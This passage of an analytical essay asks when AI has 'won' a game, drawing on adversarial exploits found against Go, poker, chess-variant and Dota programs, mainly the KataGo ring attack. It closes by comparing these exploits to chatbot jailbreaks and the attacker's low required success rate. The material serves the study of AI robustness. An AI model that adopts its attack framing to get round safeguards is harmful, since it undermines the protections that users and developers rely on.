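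Most of these losses came from how the programs simplified the cards. They grouped similar hands and played all the hands in a group the same way, while local best response treated every hand separately. Another program kept all the cards distinct but considered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 mbb per hand to this program when restricted to those sizes, but won 2,403 mbb per hand when it could use others. A failed attack can therefore mean that the attacker tried the wrong moves.

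Lisý and Bowling did not test Libratus or the winner of the 2016 competition, so their results do not show that Libratus was equally exploitable. They also did not show that a person could do what local best response did. The method calculated probabilities for up to 1,326 possible hands, using information about the program's strategy that an ordinary opponent would lack. An early version of *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to other games.

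### Obscuro and wins by luck

When a game hides information from the players, a single loss can be misleading, even if the game has no cards or dice. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. They win by capturing the opponent's king, and nobody warns them when their own king is under attack.

Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, tested their program Obscuro against the top-ranked player on Chess.com. It won 16 games and lost four. Because they played only 20 games, Obscuro's true score against that player is somewhere between about 56% and 94%, but even at 56% it would be the stronger player. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 completed games against other people.

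Yet anyone who knows this trap could beat Obscuro with some luck. White first moves the pawn in front of the queen's bishop two squares. Obscuro occasionally replies by moving the pawn in front of its queen two squares. White's queen can then move to the left edge and attack the black king along a diagonal. Obscuro can't see the queen there, and if it leaves the diagonal open, White captures the king on the third move.

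Zhang and Sandholm do not consider this a flaw, because a player who guarded against every hidden threat would fall behind elsewhere. Perfect play therefore includes some risks that occasionally lose at once. Ten of the 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself ended within six moves because one side had left this diagonal or its mirror image open. In a separate test, Obscuro won all 1,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, although even a perfect player would eventually lose a game to such an opponent.

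The trap therefore does not count as an exploit unless someone can use it to score better on average than perfect play would allow.

Nobody has calculated Obscuro's exploitability. To save time, its search leaves out some positions that could matter in theory. It also limits its randomness, choosing among at most three moves and often playing the one it rates highest. With this limit, it scored 70.2% against an otherwise identical version that randomised more freely. But an opponent who can predict Obscuro's moves knows where its pieces are, and could play almost as if there were no fog. The top-ranked player had only ten games and one night to look for patterns in its moves before the second half of the match.

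## Is the no-exploit standard the right one?

Nearly all the programs in the earlier sections beat the best people in ordinary play. They differ much more in whether anyone has found an exploit and in how hard people have looked for one.

| Game and program | Superhuman on average? | Human-simple exploit known? | How hard people looked | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, KataGo | Yes | Yes, capturing a ring | Years of public use, then trained adversaries | Old attacks yes, but new ones worked until mid-2024 |
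| Chess, Stockfish and Leela | Yes | None now; blockades worked until about 2008 | Two decades of human attempts, no published adversary | Yes |
| Dota 2 one-on-one, 2017 bot | Yes | Yes, luring creeps | More than 1,000 public games | Not shown |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | Yes, with 17 heroes | Unclear; one skilled team won ten games in a row | 78 hours of public play | Retired first |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Not shown; above 99.8% of ranked players | None shown | Few repeat games | Not tested |
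| Checkers, proved strategy | Yes, as part of Chinook | Impossible | A proof | No need |
| Limit hold'em, Cepheus | Very probably | Negligible at most | An exact calculation | No need |
| No-limit hold'em, Libratus | Yes, against four professionals | None known | 120,000 hands | Updated itself during the match |

The table lists no known exploit for chess or StarCraft, but chess players searched for about two decades, while StarCraft professionals got a handful of games each. The no-exploit standard captures differences that average strength misses. It is harder to say whether those differences should decide when a machine has won a game, and the debate over Go raised several reasons for doubt.

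### Three claims about exploits

It is easy to read too much into a successful exploit. These claims are different:

- People can exploit this particular program.
- People can exploit every program that now exists.
- People could exploit every program that anyone could ever build.

Under the no-exploit standard, machines have won a game once there is one program with no exploit simple enough for people to use. They have not yet won only if people can exploit every existing program, perhaps with a different trick for each. For machines never to win, people would have to be able to exploit every program that anyone could build.

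A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that the ring attack was a problem with KataGo rather than a fact about Go, because the adversary rarely beat Leela Zero. A member of the research team replied that Kellin Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Wang and colleagues report that people have also used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo.

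The evidence about Golaxy, a strong Chinese program, was weaker. The team member had only a video of positions it misjudged, and warned that this did not show anyone could reach such a position from an empty board. Even so, by 2023 there was good evidence that people could exploit the leading Go programs in general. Nobody has published comparable evidence about the networks released since mid-2024.

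The claim about every possible program is false if it covers programs that nobody could build in practice. The superko rule forces every game of Go to end, so in principle one could work backwards from all the possible endings, as the checkers researchers did, to find the result of perfect play and a strategy that secures it. A program that followed this strategy would have no exploit. But nobody can carry out the calculation, so the open question is about programs that someone could build.

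Results on small boards suggest that such programs are at least possible for simpler versions of Go. Tseng and colleagues report that David Wu, KataGo's creator, considers Go on an 8-by-8 board tentatively solved, though not rigorously. When they tested their own adversaries on smaller boards, the gift attack and the ninth-round ring attack started to work at 11 by 11, and the attack with bamboo joints started to work only at 15 by 15. The adversaries won some games on the two smallest boards, but by ordinary play as Black, probably because the komi there favoured Black. They had trained mainly on the full-sized board, so attacks designed for small boards may exist. Still, a smaller board leaves less room for a trap and brings a program closer to perfect play.

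Tseng and colleagues also show that no program anyone could feasibly run can pass their test, human robustness, in every conceivable environment. Their example is an opponent that plays far better than the program but resigns as soon as it detects that a human has taken over, so any human would do better than the program. This doesn't show that people can always hold a game, whatever the program, because the no-exploit standard requires a person to win by playing.

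### Can anyone show that a game is lost for good?

Under the no-exploit standard, once a machine has won a game, the win is permanent unless people become much better at learning. The standard covers every strategy a person could learn, including those nobody has thought of yet, and a stored program doesn't change. A program with no human-simple exploit today will therefore still have none in a century. But a new program could at any time win a game that machines haven't won yet.

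A single reliable exploit refutes the claim that a machine has won a game. Failed attempts to find one make the claim more credible but never prove it, because a program could withstand hundreds of attempts and still be almost certain to be exploited if people keep trying. Suppose each serious attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 failures would be fairly good evidence that the true chance is no higher than 1%. But if it is 1%, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 attempts succeeds is above 99.99%.

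Real attempts are not independent either, because people tend to try similar things. In 2023 one reader of the Go results thought that people could have found the ring attack without a computer. This reader believed that a group of players' first 1,000 ideas would include the possibility that a program might miscount the liberties of a circular group. If each idea took one player a week to test, 100 good players could test all 1,000 in ten weeks.

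Another reader replied that Go players, many of them interested in tactics against computers, had used strong open-source programs for about six years without finding the exploit. This reader compared the search to checking software for security flaws. Human reviewers tend to overlook the same flaws as each other, while automated tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs often find flaws in code that people have checked for decades. The comparison seems right, so a long human search is weaker evidence that no exploit exists than the number of people involved would suggest, and the same caution applies to the chess record.

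A third participant asked those who expected retraining to solve the problem whether they would give odds of 1,000 to 1 that researchers would find no new weakness in another 50 person-years of work. Within a year, Tseng and colleagues had found the gift attack with far less work.

Only a mathematical guarantee avoids the problem, and so far one exists for checkers and, to within a tiny margin, for two-player limit hold'em. The prediction that people have "lost for good" is well supported for chess, but in 2023 it would have been false for every Go program that people had seriously tested.

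### The case for the standard

Chess and Go are contests, and players may prepare for them however they like. Taran argued in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that people win by knowing something their opponents don't. Where they learned it may matter to the health of the game, but it doesn't change who won. A rule that disqualified wins prepared with a computer would also disqualify Shin Jin-seo's wins against KataGo.

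When people say a machine has won, they often mean that nobody can beat it, as Lee Sedol did in the remark FAR AI quotes. One person who reliably beats the program can refute that claim, whatever the program's rating.

The Go exploit carries extra weight because it involves a concept that ordinary players understand. For Taran, learning to play largely meant learning to recognise liberties and living and dead groups, and Taran had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors understood these too. An amateur of about third-dan strength made a similar point about races in which two groups try to capture each other. If one group has 21 liberties and the other has 20, a person who knows the rule can tell which will win without reading out 40 moves. If Wu's explanation of the error is right, KataGo learned a good substitute for the concept of liberties rather than the concept itself.

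Tseng and colleagues note that a person can easily teach novices to defend against the attack. They also distinguish this understanding from luck. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which might ruin an attacker's plan by accident. The researchers don't count this habit as a sound defence, because beginners will drop it once they learn that the moves are unnecessary.

The conceptual error makes KataGo's failure more striking, but a program can fail the no-exploit standard without making one. The research team distinguished its attack from replaying the key moves of a game that a program had already lost. A replay that kept working would also refute the claim that nobody can beat the program, even if the person playing it didn't understand why it worked.

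### A computer found the exploit

One complaint about Pelrine's wins was that a computer had found the trick he used. Taran responded by comparing the wins to beating Magnus Carlsen after preparing with a computer. A commenter replied with a more extreme case, in which someone queries a simulation of Carlsen millions of times while training a program to beat him. The commenter thought it borderline whether that person, using the result, would really be the one beating Carlsen.

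Taran replied that the computer would have to produce something a person could remember. Feeding the person moves during the game would be cheating, and nobody could memorise a full tree of winning replies beforehand. The computer would therefore have to compress what it has found into an idea that the person can apply in many positions. If a human trainer taught such an idea, people would call it a tactic or a strategy, and playing chess is mostly learning and applying tactics.

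This reply is a convincing defence of the standard. KataGo's own knowledge came from computer training, so forbidding computer preparation would restrict only the human side. But the objection does refute the separate claim that people outthought the machine. Pelrine had to understand the attack and adapt it during play, but a computer had found it first.

The standard also ignores how much computing it took to find the exploit. Tseng and colleagues define a separate measure for this, the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of its games without searching more than its victim. For a 50% share, this is never more than the computing that went into the victim, because an equally good copy of the victim would win half the time. If the attacker already has the victim's weights, the figure is zero, since the attacker can use them to play. A low figure means that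 an exploit takes little computing to find, but a person may still be unable to use it.

### The program stands still while people learn

A person who loses to a trick can avoid it next time, while KataGo repeats its mistake until its developers retrain it. It might therefore be fairer to treat the program and the people who maintain it as a single opponent.

Letting developers repair a program during a series can greatly change the result. Suppose an exploit wins 93% of games, roughly Pelrine's record in 2023, and the two sides play 100. A program that never changes would lose about 93. If its developers could repair it after ten games, and it won every game from then on, it would lose only about nine and win the series.

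The standard allows a system to learn, as Libratus did when it extended its strategy during its match against professionals. The objection does narrow the standard, because anyone who uses it must specify whether the system includes its updates. If it does, one early loss is not enough to show that the system has a human-simple exploit, since someone must be able to keep winning as the system changes.

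KataGo would have failed the no-exploit standard even if its updates had been counted. Against the retrained network of May 2023, Wang and colleagues' original adversary won only 119 of 2,050 games when the network examined a single position per move, and none of 50 when it examined 32. But after further training, the adversary won 7 of 40 games against the same network searching 100,000 positions per move. The retrained network could still be beaten with a ring, whereas a person who understood how to save one ring would have known how to save the next.

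### No champion has faced a million trial games

The adversary played about a million games against KataGo, which could not remember any of them. Nobody can test a person this way. At two hours each, a million games would take about 228 years without a break, and a human champion would have to forget each one. The adversary also started with early, weak versions of KataGo, which is like playing the champion as a child and then at each later stage of their career. Perhaps every strong player has a blind spot that such a search would find.

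In a discussion of Pelrine's wins, one commenter imagined a program that travels back in time to replay the same game against a Go professional millions of times, and a strong amateur who then studies the results. The commenter thought the professional might have a wrong idea that led to the same oversight in a certain type of position, but wasn't sure. Taran doubted that a generally weak player could exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play, and thought a search would find only flaws that another top grandmaster could use.

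Nobody can run the experiment, so we have little reason to trust either guess. This seriously weakens any argument from the Go result that human understanding is sounder than a machine's, but it doesn't affect the no-exploit standard, which depends only on whether a person can beat the machine. People are protected because nobody can copy and reset them, and a program lacks that protection if its developers publish its weights.

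Another version of the objection is that the standard demands more of machines than anyone has ever demanded of human champions. It does, since champions can lose games, sometimes to weaker players who have prepared well, and remain champions. It would be wrong to use the standard to decide who is the better player. But the claim that no person can win any more is much stronger than the claim that a player is the champion, so it needs a stricter test.

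### Nobody has fixed what counts as simple

The line between an exploit simple enough for a human and a machine's strategy is not always clear. Luring creeps away from the one-on-one Dota 2 bot clearly counts as simple, but the method that won ten games in a row against OpenAI Five is harder to classify.

Tseng and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they defined human robustness. They borrowed patent law's standard of a person with "ordinary skill in the art", meaning someone with normal knowledge of a field who is not a genius. They added that one could instead use a layperson, an amateur, a professional or a world champion, and could choose how consistently that person has to succeed.

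There is no agreed threshold for calling an exploit "simple", though some cases are clear. Researchers can instead report who learned the exploit and how often it worked. The standard then becomes a series of more specific claims, such as "no amateur can beat this program" and "no professional can beat this program", and a program may satisfy one but not the other.

Taran also worried about exploits that are too simple. If the adversary discovered that two silly opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke, Taran would not say that anyone who played them had beaten Carlsen. That intuition is about whether the player deserves credit. When the question is whether a machine has won, a very simple exploit counts against the machine more than a complicated one, because more people can use it. A developer could hardly claim victory for a program that lost whenever its opponent played two particular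 moves.

### Most users need average strength

People mostly use KataGo to review their games and to practise. Wu estimates that dangerous large rings arise in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. Someone who reviews a game every day would meet one at most about once every three years, and an occasional bad evaluation would do little harm. A program that gained 100 Elo points and kept its blind spot would serve this person better than one that lost 100 points and had no blind spot.

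This objection rules out the no-exploit standard as a general measure of how good or useful a program is. Tseng and colleagues ran into the conflict when their nine rounds of defence weakened the network at ordinary play.

The rate of one in a thousand applies to games in which nobody is trying to form a ring, but an opponent who knows the attack can try for one in every game. Wang and colleagues mention that similar failures could be much more serious in automated trading and self-driving cars. In a game, the worst case matters whenever somebody claims that people can no longer win.

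### What Wu, Gleave and Kosoy concluded

Wu's description, "superhuman on average," and that of FAR AI's Adam Gleave, "typically superhuman," both depend on who is playing. Neither would still fit KataGo if most of its opponents used a working exploit. Both are accurate if they are taken to refer to ordinary play, and neither man claimed that people had regained the lead in Go.

FAR AI has used "superhuman" less consistently. Its summary in *Beyond the board* calls the programs "supposedly superhuman" and, in the next sentence, "far superhuman". Both descriptions can be right only if "superhuman" refers to worst-case play in the first and average play in the second.

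After the defences failed, Gleave told Scientific American in 2024 that if researchers can't fix such a weakness in Go, they have little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks, prompts that trick chatbots into giving out information they are meant to withhold. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, was more cautious in the same article. He said the results might superficially suggest that people will keep important cognitive advantages for some time, but that the main lesson was how poorly we understand the systems we build.

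Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, had gone further in February 2023. She was surprised that a person could learn the exploit without enormous effort, though not that a program could find one. She took this as some evidence that deep learning lacks something important that general intelligence requires, and that larger models alone would not supply it.

Kosoy anticipated the reply that people might have similar weaknesses if someone could search a brain as directly as the adversary searched KataGo. She could believe that some bizarre strategy would defeat a Go professional, perhaps by causing something like a seizure, but she found it hard to believe that another person could easily learn to use it. A trick that worked on a professional once probably wouldn't work again, whereas a program needs many examples of an attack to learn a defence.

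People offered Kosoy several counterexamples. Stage magicians reliably deceive human perception, and con artists exploit predictable mistakes. Chess players prepare moves that are not objectively best but lead a human opponent into trouble. Kosoy answered that she knew of no magician who could win at Go just by playing a strange sequence of moves. She also thought the ring attack was much odder than chess preparation, because it makes no sense as Go strategy and even a novice can beat the adversary that uses it.

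Her answer to the magicians is fair, because their tricks use far more than the legal moves of a game. But the comparison with chess preparation is closer than she allowed. In both cases a player accepts an objectively worse position because a particular opponent is likely to make a mistake. The cases differ in how bad the position is and how basic the mistake is.

Other commenters focused on how the adversary had trained. One said that it could practise as long as it needed against an almost exact copy of its target and in effect read the target's mind. Kosoy replied that, as far as she understood, it had only trained against a frozen opponent. The commenter conceded that the mind-reading might have been a misunderstanding. It was a reasonable description, though, because the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves.

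Another participant suggested that Kosoy's argument was really about how much experience a system needs to learn, and noted that some researchers expect larger models to need less. The networks in the 2024 Go experiments were small compared with modern language models. KataGo's had between 26 and 47 million parameters, and the adversaries' had about one million. One reader of the Go results speculated that networks of this kind might have to be about a thousand times larger before most such weaknesses disappeared, but nobody has tested this in Go.

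The later experiments support Kosoy's case in one respect, because the weakness also appeared in a transformer, so the convolutional design is not the only cause. But if self-play is the cause, as Tseng and colleagues suspect, the exploit is mainly evidence about programs that learn by playing copies of themselves. That would also cast doubt on Gleave's inference about chatbots, which developers train quite differently.

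The Go result would be strong evidence for Kosoy's conclusion only if the same kind of search would probably find no weakness in a human professional that an amateur could learn to exploit. Nobody can run that experiment. She did establish that the exploit's simplicity was surprising. Many people expected that a machine could somehow beat KataGo, but an attack that a person can learn and carry out alone needs more explanation.

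### Winning without dominating

A player who dominates a game wins by being better at it, and keeps winning even after an opponent corrects a particular mistake. Without the ring attack, however, Pelrine would have lost nearly every game to the programs he beat.

Winning with an exploit, even at a large handicap, does not show that the winner plays well. Pelrine, an amateur, won after giving a KataGo program nine extra stones, while Shin, the top-ranked player in the world, won his match after receiving two. If these handicaps measured strength in the usual way, Pelrine would be about eleven stones stronger than Shin, which is absurd.

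According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. This is true of ordinary Go, in which people had lost their dominance by 2017. Pelrine's exploit did not restore that dominance, but it showed that people can lose dominance without losing the ability to win, which they still had in Go several years later.

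## How claims of AI victory should be worded and tested

The ring attack refutes some claims that machines have won Go but not others, depending on their wording. Researchers who date or forecast AI progress have to put such claims in writing, and several of the milestones they use are worded without mentioning exploits.

### Milestones that researchers use

Grace dates superhuman Go to 2017, in work published by the research group AI Impacts. Her test is whether a program would win more than half its games against the best human player. She labels this "superhuman level" in a heading but "top human-level play" in her conclusion, so she seems to use the two phrases for the same thing. The ring attack doesn't change her date if the champion plays as champions did in 2017, but the test becomes much harder for the program if the champion may first spend a year looking for its mistakes.

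Other researchers rank systems by the share of people they outperform. The best-known scale, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. A copy of the table on the blog Zbigatron lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Virtuoso and Stockfish as Superhuman. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still uses the same wording for the top level.

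An exploit's effect on a program's level can depend on how performance is measured and how many people know the exploit. Suppose that outperforming someone at Go means winning most games against them, and that the sample contains 1,000 skilled players. If only one of them knows the ring attack, KataGo outperforms the other 999, which makes it a Virtuoso but not Superhuman. If 11 know it, KataGo outperforms 98.9% and drops to Expert, although the program hasn't changed. If performance instead means a rating from ordinary games, KataGo stays at the top however many people know the attack. Morris and colleagues call their placement of the example systems approximate and say that a definite classification would need a standard set of tests.

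Google DeepMind has also been inconsistent about the top level. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats Deep Blue as an early case of superhuman performance, though the earlier table put it one level lower. It also describes superhuman performance in Go as "convincingly demonstrated", citing papers on AlphaGo and its successor from 2016 and 2017. Kellin Pelrine had won games against KataGo two years before the 2025 paper. The statement is true of ordinary play, and adding "on average" would have made that clear.

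*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the company's newer framework, proposes comparing systems with a broad sample of adults on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. It mentions a stricter test, in which a system would have to match the best score in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. In Go, for example, a sample of 1,000 players might easily include nobody who knows the ring attack.

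Burnell and colleagues also want the test questions kept private, so that no system can have seen the answers. An exploit poses the opposite risk, because a person finds it by studying the system. A test that people and machines take separately can't reveal exploits.

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when a program that saw only a video of the screen would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time. The median answer, according to Korzekwa, was an even chance by 2021. Under this wording, an exploit would count against the program only if the best players used it. The little-known player who won seven of ten games against AlphaStar would not count, but Serral, the former world champion, would have counted if he had learned to do the same. The milestone, as Korzekwa describes it, doesn't specify how many practice games the best players get.

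The milestone was hard to judge even without exploits. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* changed its verdict on this milestone and one other after publication, which worsened the experts' Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, from 0.19 to 0.21. One point under discussion was whether the program could use more than the video during training. Such wording can also stay in use for years. AI Impacts put almost the same questions to 2,778 researchers in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, seven years after the 2016 survey.

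Korzekwa asked a stricter question in his own small survey. He asked when a program playing at human speed and seeing only the screen would be "very clearly better than the best humans" at StarCraft II. By this he meant a program that would persuade almost anyone that the game was "solved", in the loose sense. The median of the 20 usable answers was two years.

He also said that for AlphaStar to have been easily exploitable all along, its flaws would have to be so numerous and obvious that any skilled player could find one within a few games. The best human players, he argued, don't have enough such flaws to affect their games regularly. This is a sensible test for a first encounter, but KataGo would have passed it, since the public played the program for years without finding its blind spot.

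### The Arimaa and Fredkin prizes

The organisers of a prize must decide in advance what people may do to beat the machine. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, thought about this unusually carefully. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, he invented Arimaa, a game that people could play with a chess set but that would be difficult for computers. Players make up to four steps per turn, can push and pull weaker pieces, and try to get a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side of the board. A player has about 17,000 legal moves on an average turn.

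Syed offered $10,000 for the first program to beat a chosen human player in an annual match before 2020. The official Arimaa page for the 2004 match gives these conditions:

- The program ran on an ordinary computer costing no more than about $1,000, so that a win would reflect better software.
- Nobody could alter the program by hand between the play-offs and the end of the match, but it could study past games and modify itself automatically.
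- The human player could study the past games between rounds. During play, the human could try out moves on a board or a computer, but could not use anything that suggested moves.
- After the match, the play-off programs went into a public online game room, where anyone could practise against them for the following year.
- A winning team had to describe its program in a journal before it received the money.

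Developers also had to enter their programs in at least 20 rated games beforehand, including six against at least three different people. Games in which a program deliberately used less than its full time did not count. This made it harder for a team to hide its program's real strength until the match.

These rules tested for exploits much better than a single exhibition match would have. They gave people the means and a year to search for a weakness, though they did not require anyone to do so. The organisers later chose three human defenders per year, who each played three games. The results on the official Arimaa site add up to 82 human wins in the 97 games played from 2004 to 2014.

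*Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, by David Wu, who later created KataGo, describes how some human players "swindled" programs, turning lost games around by sacrificing many pieces to start an attack with a rabbit. The programs took the pieces, although pieces elsewhere on the board could not affect the attack in time. Most programs simply added up the advantages of a position, so a large gain in material could outweigh a threat to end the game.

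Wu changed how his program, SHARP, evaluated these positions. If g and s are the chances that Gold and Silver win soon through their threats, and p is Gold's chance in a longer game, then Gold's overall chance is

g + p · (1 − g − s).

Suppose Gold is far ahead in material, so p is 0.95, but Silver's attack has a 40% chance of winning at once and Gold has no attack. Gold's overall chance of winning is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, and a safer move that leaves Gold with fewer pieces may be better. In games against other versions of SHARP, the change added only about 15 Elo points, equivalent to an expected score of 52%. It may have helped much more against people who knew the swindle. Wu also checked his test results for cycles, which would have shown that Elo ratings fitted them poorly.

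In 2015 SHARP won 28 of 30 screening games against people and then beat the three defenders seven games to two. It won the challenge on 18 April, along with a prize that had grown to $12,000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *David J. Wu*.

Nine games is still a small sample. SHARP won its three-game series against each of the three defenders, and a program exactly as good as each of them would do that one time in eight. The challenge took place every year, so such a program would have about an even chance of winning the prize at least once in five years. Wu thought SHARP had probably needed some luck. He described it as competitive or favoured against the best people, but not yet "unambiguously dominant".

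SHARP's win also ended the challenge. For 11 years people had been able to practise against old programs and defend their title, but no later official challenge gave them the same chance against SHARP. In July 2015 SHARP, with some human help, began a game against a team of people at one move per week. Wu expected the team to be the favourite.

The Fredkin Prize for chess had no comparable arrangement for letting people study the machine. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* says the $100,000 award required defeating the world champion under standard tournament conditions. Smaller awards were given for reaching lower levels, including $10,000 in 1989 for the first machine to play at the level of an international master, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Deep Blue's three main creators shared the top prize in 1997, the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*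 reports.

Deep Blue met the condition for the prize, which rewarded the first win over a champion. It used specially built hardware, and Kasparov had seen none of the new version's practice games. His lack of access is no reason to dispute the award, but six games against an unfamiliar opponent could not show that people had no way to exploit the machine.

### A scale with an adversarial stage

A question on LessWrong, *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, proposed a scale that does mention exploits:

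- Subhuman: the system is worse than a top human.
- Superhuman: it is better than people at normal versions of the task.
- Adversarial: people find tricks that let them outperform it.
- "God phase": people lose even when they use such tricks.

The author placed AlphaStar in the adversarial stage and chess programs in the last one, and noted that a system can skip the adversarial stage. The scale usefully separates ordinary play from play against an opponent who is looking for mistakes. But the order is misleading, because a program may enter the adversarial stage without changing. The versions of KataGo that Pelrine beat were just as exploitable before anyone knew about the ring attack. If no exploit is known, the scale also can't distinguish a program that has reached the last stage from one that nobody has tested properly.

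It would be better to report a program's average strength separately from what people know about exploits: that one works, that none has worked after a stated amount of searching, or that a proof rules them out.

A reply to the question made a similar point about averages. If a system wins 95% of its games, it matters whether an opponent can steer the game towards the kind of position where it loses the other 5%. The reply added that human tournament players often choose slightly weaker strategies that are less likely to collapse, while AI training is more likely to keep strategies that merely win more often than they lose.

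### The strongest player it beats and the weakest who beats it

The same reply suggested replacing the single verdict with two figures: the highest-ranked person the system beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats the system more than 60% of the time. Its author called the percentages semi-arbitrary, but they fit together well. If there are no draws, an opponent who wins exactly 60% of games leaves the system with 40%. By Elo's formula, that opponent's lead is

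400 · log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 70 points.

If Elo ratings described everyone correctly, there would be one point in the rankings below which the system won more than 40% of its games against every player and above which it lost more than 60%. The strongest player the system beats and the weakest player who beats it would therefore both rank near that point. If someone ranked far below the strongest player it beats can also beat the system regularly, something other than ordinary strength is deciding the games.

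Judging by the ratings, the strongest player that the 2023 versions of KataGo can beat is the best in the world. The weakest player known to beat them is Pelrine, a strong amateur. He won 14 of 15 games, which puts the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for his win rate at about 72%, well above the threshold. A leading chess engine would also beat the world's best player, but nobody is known to beat it.

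The figures apply only to a particular version of a program. Pelrine's few wins against the KataGo network of December 2023 do not show that he could win 60% of games, so the second entry for that network is "nobody known". Such an entry can also result from a lack of effort, so it needs a note on who tried and for how long.

### What a run of wins can prove

People often support a claim of victory with an unbroken series of wins. If a program's true chance of losing each game is q, it will get through n independent games without a loss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

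(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a program plays n games without a loss, its loss rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it loses less than one game in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 games without a loss. The approximation is too rough for very short runs. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot won six games in a row against the professional Sumail, for which the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39%, rather than 50%.

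An upper limit on a program's loss rate applies only to opponents like those in the sample. For example, the passing adversary lost 1,000 straight games to the patched KataGo, which puts KataGo's loss rate against that opponent below 0.3%. But the next adversary beat the same program nearly every time.

A mixed sample of opponents may also miss an exploit. Suppose one player in a thousand knows a trick that wins 93% of the time, everyone else always loses, and the program plays 1,000 opponents chosen at random. On average, it loses 0.093% of its games, and it has about a 39% chance of winning all 1,000. Yet any of those opponents could beat it regularly after learning the trick.

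Testers should search for an exploit first and measure its success afterwards. A person can try any method against a fixed version of the program for as long as the rules allow. Once they think a method works, they play a set number of new games, and every result counts. If there are no draws, 15 wins in 20 would be good evidence that the method wins more than half the time, since someone who wins half their games on average would win at least 15 only about 2% of the time.

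### What a full report would state

Anyone announcing a victory for either side should state the eight things in this table, which compares SHARP's win with Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match against KataGo.

| Item | SHARP at Arimaa | KataGo against Shin at Go |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The 2015 program | Network not reported |
| Computing budget | Ordinary desktop hardware | 20 seconds a move on four graphics cards |
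| Handicap | None | Two stones for Shin, half a point of komi for KataGo |
| Access for preparation | 30 screening games against people; public practice against earlier programs | Shin trained with AI daily; access to the match version not reported |
| Number of attempts | Nine games by three people | Three games by one person |
| Whether the system may learn | Automatically, under the 2004 rules | Not reported |
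| Search for exploits | Left to the players | None reported; Shin did not use the known exploit |
| Date | April 2015 | July 2026 |

Leaving out one item can reverse the meaning of a result, as happened when headlines omitted Shin's handicap. The version and date matter because developers may since have fixed a weakness or introduced one. The computing budget matters because an attack that works at 512 visits may fail at 4,096.

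The size of the search for exploits is the hardest item to quantify. A useful account would include who searched, how skilled they were, how many hours they spent, and how much computing power any adversary used. It would also list the ideas that failed, since many attempts may have been alike.

A claim that includes these details can be both short and accurate. For Go in December 2026, one such claim is that the best programs are superhuman on average, that an amateur reliably beat leading programs in 2023 with a method another program had discovered, and that nobody has published a serious attempt to beat the networks released since mid-2024. Readers could not tell which of these facts the shorter claim "AI has mastered Go" covers.

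### How far this applies to language models

Adam Gleave compared the weakness in Go programs to jailbreaks in chatbots. In the same Scientific American article, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the Go study some of the strongest evidence yet that making advanced models behave reliably is difficult. But only tests on chatbots can show whether developers can fix such weaknesses in them.

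Recent work on measuring AI supports part of the comparison. Burnell and colleagues note that the same AI system can give very different results when it repeats a task, especially a complex, multi-step one. An average score may therefore hide serious failures, as a win rate does in Go. They also recommend testing the complete system, including its tools, because results for the bare model may not show how it performs in use. This is similar to counting a Go program's search and updates as part of the opponent. But their evidence concerns variation in ordinary tests and shows little about how easily a determined person can cause a failure.

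The comparison weakens when one tries to define a win. A game of Go has a result that both players accept and a value under perfect play, but a conversation has neither. Two people may disagree about whether an answer was harmful, or whether the user could easily have found it elsewhere. Korzekwa made a similar point about driving, which has no simple win or loss, and novel writing, which has no clear measure of quality. He suggested that researchers might learn more by following overall progress than by comparing people and machines directly.

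An attacker has far more to try against a chatbot than against KataGo, because a chatbot's user can write almost anything, while KataGo's opponent can only place a stone, pass or resign. But a chatbot can refuse a request, and its developers can block a user or change the system during an attack, whereas a Go program has to answer each move within the rules.

An attacker may also need to succeed far less often than a Go player does. A trick that wins one game in a hundred is useless against KataGo, but a prompt that extracts forbidden information once in a hundred attempts may be enough. A developer who reports that a chatbot refused 99% of harmful requests therefore needs to say how many times each attacker could try.
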